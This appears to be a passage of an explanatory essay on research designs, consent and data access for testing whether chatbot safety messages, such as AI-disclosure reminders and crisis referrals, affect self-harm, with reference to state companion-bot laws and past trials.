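A third approach is a *case-crossover study*, in which researchers take people who have harmed themselves and check whether they were more likely to have received a message just before the episode than at an earlier time. Because the study compares each person only with themselves, it controls for anything about them that stays the same, such as their sex, childhood or a long-standing illness.

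Take 1,000 users whom hospitals treated for self-harm. For each, researchers check whether a reminder appeared in the 24 hours before the episode and whether one appeared in the same 24 hours a week earlier. People with a reminder in both periods, or in neither, provide no information. Suppose that 90 had one only before the episode and 60 had one only in the earlier week. The odds ratio is

90 / 60 = 1.5,

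with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 2.1.

This comparison can mislead because people change in the days before they harm themselves. Someone in a worsening crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours and so get more reminders, which would produce the same ratio of 1.5 even if the reminders had no effect. The problem is worse for crisis referrals, because the classifier looks for exactly this kind of change.

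A company could largely solve the problem for timed reminders by skipping a random fifth of them and keeping a record. For each person who harmed themselves, researchers would then find the first session in the preceding day that had lasted long enough for a reminder. If reminders have no effect, about 80% of those sessions should have included one, however distressed the users were and however long they had been chatting. Out of 500 such sessions, that is 400. If 430 had included a reminder, the estimated risk after a reminder would be

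(430 / 0.8) / (70 / 0.2) = 1.54

times the risk after a skipped one, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If only 370 had, reminders would look protective.

This version is much easier to run because researchers need outcome data only for people who harmed themselves. However, the reminder must not affect which of those people they find. Researchers also learn only about the day or so after a reminder, so they could miss harm that builds up over months, such as slow withdrawal from other people.

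### Launch dates and state laws

Researchers can use the delays in a staged launch to study a new message. A company that wants all its users to have a new reminder within ten weeks could switch it on for a random tenth of accounts each week. The accounts that don't have it yet would provide a fair comparison, and no one would wait long. But ten weeks is too short to record much self-harm, so a staged launch is better for detecting a sharp rise in distress or in the number of people who leave the service.

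State laws create longer delays, though not random ones. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists three states with laws already in effect (New York, California and Hawaii) and nine more whose laws start in 2027. Researchers could use these dates in a difference-in-differences analysis of suicides or emergency visits for self-harm. They should compare each state whose law takes effect with states whose laws have not started yet, because the effect may still be growing in states that started earlier.

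All 12 laws require both a notice that the chatbot is AI and a procedure for referring suicidal users to help. If self-harm changed after a law took effect, researchers could not tell from a simple comparison which requirement was responsible. Some states require repeated reminders for all users, and others only for minors. Adults in both groups of states get crisis referrals, so comparing these adults would come closer to isolating the effect of the reminders. This comparison would fail if companies showed everyone in the country the same notice because it was easier, and researchers could check that only if the companies revealed what they displayed and when.

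The main weakness of this design is that few of a state's residents spend three hours at a time with a companion chatbot. Suppose that the people who get reminders account for 3% of suicides in a state with 2,000 a year, and that reminders raise their risk by a quarter. That would mean 15 more deaths a year, but a total of 2,000 typically varies by about 45 from year to year by chance alone. This design could detect a very large effect, or a smaller one with detailed data on heavy users, but a null result in state death counts would be very weak evidence that reminders have no effect.

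California's three-hour notice requirement for minors may lapse six months before its replacement begins. If companies stopped sending the reminder during that gap, researchers could study the effect, but companies have little reason to switch it off for half a year. The replacement will begin at the same time as the new limits on children's use, so a change in teenagers' self-harm after that date would have several possible causes.

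### What California's reports will contain

California's *SB 243* (2025) requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. Each report must include the number of crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for dealing with suicidal ideation. The office will post the data on its website.

The reported number of notices will be very hard to interpret. If an operator reports 200,000 notices one year and 300,000 the next, it may have gained users, lowered its classifier's threshold, or shown more notices to the same people. Its users may also have been in more distress. Telling these apart would require at least the number of users and the number of different people who saw a notice. The law restricts the report to the listed items and bars personal information, so an operator would have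 to publish those figures separately. The list does not include break reminders or reminders that the chatbot is not human.

In an early draft, the California Legislature also asked how many times operators had detected suicidal ideation and how many times a chatbot had raised the subject. The first count would at least have shown how often detection led to a referral. BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* describes annual public reporting in Washington as well. New York requires none, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

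The descriptions of procedures may be more useful than the counts. If a company changes how it responds to suicidal messages, successive reports could show roughly when, and researchers could check outcome data from other sources for a change around that time.

### Linking chats to hospital and death records

To study self-harm directly, researchers have to link what each user was shown to what later happened to that user. The company could send each user's identifying details and a study number to a trusted third party, which would match them to hospital and death records. Researchers would receive the study numbers, messages and outcomes, but no names. The company would not learn which of its users had been in hospital.

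Outcomes were much easier to track in the outreach trial. Simon and colleagues included only people insured by the health systems running the trial, so insurance claims recorded treatment at outside hospitals, and the systems already matched their members to state death records. Since chatbot companies know so little about who their users are, it may be simpler to ask a health system's patients whether they use a chatbot and would share their logs.

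Linkage suits every kind of message, including crisis referrals, and provides the most important outcome. It does not address confounding on its own, so it is most valuable when someone has already randomised the messages.

A *case-control study* may be the only affordable way to study deaths. Researchers would ask the families of people who died by suicide for permission to study their chats, and would ask living users of similar age, sex and background for theirs. They would compare the share of each group that had seen the message in, say, the previous week. If a fifth of the living users had seen it, 320 deaths and 1,280 living users would give about 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.5. A randomised trial would need to record fewer deaths, about 190, but would have to follow more than a million people to do so.

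The cases should come from coroners' or medical examiners' records, because press reports and lawsuits leave out families who never found the conversations.

Choosing the living users for comparison is even harder. Ordinary users of the same age will have been far less distressed, so comparing them with the users who died will make banners appear to cause deaths even if they don't. Researchers could ask clinicians to rate each person's suicide risk from messages written before any banner appeared, without telling the clinicians who had died, and then compare people with similar ratings. This would reduce the confounding but not remove it, because some people conceal how close they are to an attempt.

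California's new law for children will preserve part of the evidence such a study needs. From July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy, an operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, in a form that others can use, if it notifies a parent of an imminent threat or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot. Parents can still request their child's data under the state's privacy law. The law has no similar retention requirement for children who came to no harm, so the company may have deleted the conversations that researchers would need for comparison.

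### Consent from people in crisis

Koko's work shows how badly a well-meant experiment can be received. In 2022, it ran a second randomised test, this time with users aged 18 to 25 whose posts on other platforms had contained words suggesting they were at risk. Software directed them to Koko, where some got a crisis hotline number and others got a one-minute exercise that ended in a simple safety plan and also included hotline information. The results covered 374 people, with follow-up after ten minutes. Participants consented only to Koko's privacy policy and terms of service.

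Stony Brook University, where a co-author worked, classified its part of the study as not human-subjects research, because its staff only analysed anonymised data that Koko had collected. The usual rules on consent therefore did not apply. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called it unethical to experiment with unproven interventions on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute asked whether anyone had checked if participants later died.

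Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, answered that another consent form at that point would have driven many people away before they got help. He also argued that platforms do very little for users in crisis and that Koko was at least measuring what worked. Critics separately faulted Koko in 2023 for using OpenAI's GPT-3 to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. Morris replied that both senders and recipients had opted in, as Hepburn reports in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*.

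Morris has a good point about the consent form. A suicidal person should not have to get through a page of legal text to reach a phone number, and both groups in the 2022 test were offered the hotline. But this is a reason to ask an ethics board to waive consent, which boards can do, not a reason to skip the review. It also does not explain why the published follow-up was so short. A company could avoid much of the difficulty by asking users, long before any crisis, whether they would take part in tests of safety messages.

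The outreach trial's control group, unlike Koko's, never heard about the study. Simon and colleagues used a modified *Zelen design*, in which researchers randomise people first and seek consent only from those offered something new. They argued that a trial limited to people who had agreed to outreach could not show what happens when a health system contacts everyone at risk.

United States rules allow researchers to skip consent only if a study adds no more than minimal risk, a standard that seems hard to apply to patients with frequent suicidal thoughts. After long discussions with ethics boards and federal officials, the team distinguished the danger the patients were already in from any danger the study added. Patients in usual care would get the same care as they would have without the study. The others would get an offer they could refuse, and the invitation promised no benefit. Some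 people consulted had worried that repeated invitations were intrusive, and others that they did too little for people at such risk. With advice from people who had been suicidal themselves, the team chose a limit of three rounds of invitations.

The reasoning was careful, but the trial then found more self-harm among people offered the skills course. The decision to waive consent wasn't necessarily wrong, since nobody knew this beforehand and the increase may partly be chance. But the fact that people are only offered an intervention is weak evidence that it is safe. A board that waives consent for a test of chatbot messages should treat low risk as an assumption and require the researchers to monitor it.

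### Sending, withholding and stopping

Where no law requires them, researchers can easily justify withholding untested break reminders or reminders that the system is not human, because no one knows whether people lose anything without them. In a trial of crisis referrals, however, every group should get some route to human help. No trial has shown that displaying a crisis line number prevents suicide, but a person who has just disclosed a plan and would have called should not miss the number because of random assignment.

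Sending an untested message needs a justification, just as a trial does, but companies rarely have to give one. A company that shows a new reminder to everybody on the same day exposes more people to an unknown risk than a trial would, and learns almost nothing about the reminder's effects. Users may still object more to the trial, which is understandable if they suspect that the company is testing what keeps them online. The company should therefore fix the outcomes and the stopping rule and publish the plan before the trial begins.

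Stopping rules can be hard to apply. An ethics board ruled that the outreach trial's regular checks for harm could not use the records of anyone who had actively refused a programme. Simon and Shortreed report that 22% of those offered care management and 13% of those offered skills training declined. Leaving them out respected their refusal but biased the comparison with usual care, because that group still included people who would have declined.

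Suppose that 3% of each group will harm themselves, and that a fifth of people would decline an offer and have half the average risk. Without them, the rate in the group that got the offer is

(3% − 0.2 × 1.5%) / 0.8 = 3.4%.

The programme appears to raise self-harm by an eighth even though it has done nothing.

The team knew about this bias and had permission to add the missing records if a warning appeared. A warning appeared at the last interim check. When the programmers included everyone, the difference fell below the threshold, and the monitoring board recommended completing the trial. The final analysis, with more complete data, found more self-harm in the skills group. The exclusions had partly caused the earlier warning, but its disappearance did not rule out harm. Simon and Shortreed now think interim checks should include everyone randomised. They also want researchers to be able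 to talk to the monitoring board, which the trial team could not do directly.

Checking results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a message has no effect and a team checks five times using the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 14% chance that at least one check will look significant. Researchers therefore usually require stronger evidence at early checks. Delays in the data are another problem. Simon and colleagues expected some data on suicide attempts to take three months or more to reach them. A popular chatbot could send a harmful message to millions of people in that time, so the safest protection is to start with a small group.

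The outreach team planned no early checks for benefit, because stopping early would only have returned everyone to usual care. A chatbot company, by contrast, could send an effective message to all its users the next day. It should still be slow to do so, because statistically significant early results tend to overestimate the benefit.

### Who holds the data

Nearly all of these designs depend on companies that have reasons not to check whether their reminders do harm. They can keep describing a reminder as a safety feature if they never check, whereas finding harm would force them to change the product and might give evidence to people suing them. Independent researchers therefore need access to the data, but suicidal conversations are among the most private things a person can write, and removing names does not make them anonymous.

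The April version of California's SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to set up a process through which qualified researchers could get anonymised, aggregated data from child safety audits, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law omits this process. Operators will publish only high-level summaries of the audits, and reports that the attorney general obtains are confidential. Even the aggregated data in the April version would not have been enough to measure a message's effect, because researchers need to know what each person saw and what happened to them afterwards.

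A workable arrangement would keep the conversations on a secure system that neither the company's product team nor the researchers can copy from. Researchers would submit their analyses to run on that system and receive only totals. An outside body would hold the list of who was assigned to which group, and the contract would give the company no veto over publication. For many questions, researchers would need only the time of each message and the length of each session, not the text of the conversations.

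Participants also need to know who will read their answers, and when. Some will hide suicidal thoughts if researchers promise to call anyone who reports them, as Knorr and Ammerman found. If researchers don't plan to call, participants must understand that nobody is monitoring their answers as they come in.

### A programme for testing a non-human reminder

Suppose the company that runs a companion app wants to find out whether it is safe to tell users "You are talking to an AI, not a person" after every hour of continuous chat. One group gets this reminder and the comparison group does not. In both groups, the chatbot discloses that it is AI at the start, answers honestly if someone asks, and refers people in danger to crisis help. The study includes only adults in places where the law does not require repeated reminders for adults, which rules out New York.

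| Stage | Participants | Main outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four-week randomised trial | Lonely adults who use the app most days and have not recently attempted suicide | Loneliness and feeling like a burden | 1,750 people |
| 2. Micro-randomised trial over six weeks | Adults with recent suicidal thoughts, each with a safety plan and a clinician to call | Distress and wish to die two hours later | 300 people, 12 occasions each |
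| 3. One-year randomised trial | Adult users who agree to let researchers link their records | Hospital-treated self-harm or suicide | 112,000 people, 630 events |

The first stage recruits lonely people because critics expect the reminder to hurt them most. It starts with 1,750 people so that, if a fifth drop out, 700 remain in each group, which could detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. A survey company should collect the answers, as in the French trial, so that people who quit the app because of the reminder stay in the study. The programme stops after this stage if the reminder group is clearly lonelier or feels more like a burden.

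The second stage tests for brief reactions in people at higher risk. If participants answer 70% of the surveys, it could detect a change as small as about 0.11 standard deviations in a person's own ratings. A clear rise in the wish to die after reminders would end the programme, even if the ratings recovered by morning, because a person can attempt suicide during a single bad night. A null result would allow the third stage to begin but would not show that the reminder is safe.

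The sample size for the third stage is based on a guess that 0.5% of people without the reminder will have a recorded episode of self-harm in a year. These users are probably at higher risk than average, but many episodes never reach a hospital. At that rate, by the standard formula, 112,000 people would provide the 630 events needed to detect a 25% increase. If only 30% of users agree to the linkage, the company would have to invite about 370,000. At the average American suicide rate, only about 18 participants would die by suicide, far too few to compare the groups, so the trial would answer the question for self-harm but not for suicide deaths.

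An independent board would check the results after 160, 320 and 480 events, each time analysing everyone randomised. It would stop the trial if the hazard ratio were at least three standard errors above 1, which means about 1.61 at the first check, 1.40 at the second and 1.32 at the third. The first check would detect a doubling of self-harm caused by the reminder about nine times in ten, but a 25% increase only about one time in 20.

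Starting all 112,000 people on the same day would be a mistake. About 160 would harm themselves within three months, and because records arrive three months late, another 160 would do so before the board saw the first figures. Enrolling 10,000 people first and waiting for their records would slow the trial but limit the harm if the reminder were much worse than expected.

Everyone would also answer a few questions about isolation when they joined, and the board would apply the same stopping rule separately to isolated users. If isolated users accounted for 250 of the events, the trial could detect an increase of about 42% among them but could miss a smaller one.

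At the end of the trial, a hazard ratio above about 1.17 would be significant evidence of harm, and the company should withdraw the reminder. A ratio below about 1.07 would rule out an increase of 25% or more. A ratio between the two would be consistent with both no increase and an increase of 25% or more, and the company would have to extend the trial or decide without an answer. Even if the trial found harm, operators in New York would have to keep showing a reminder every three hours until the legislature changed the law.
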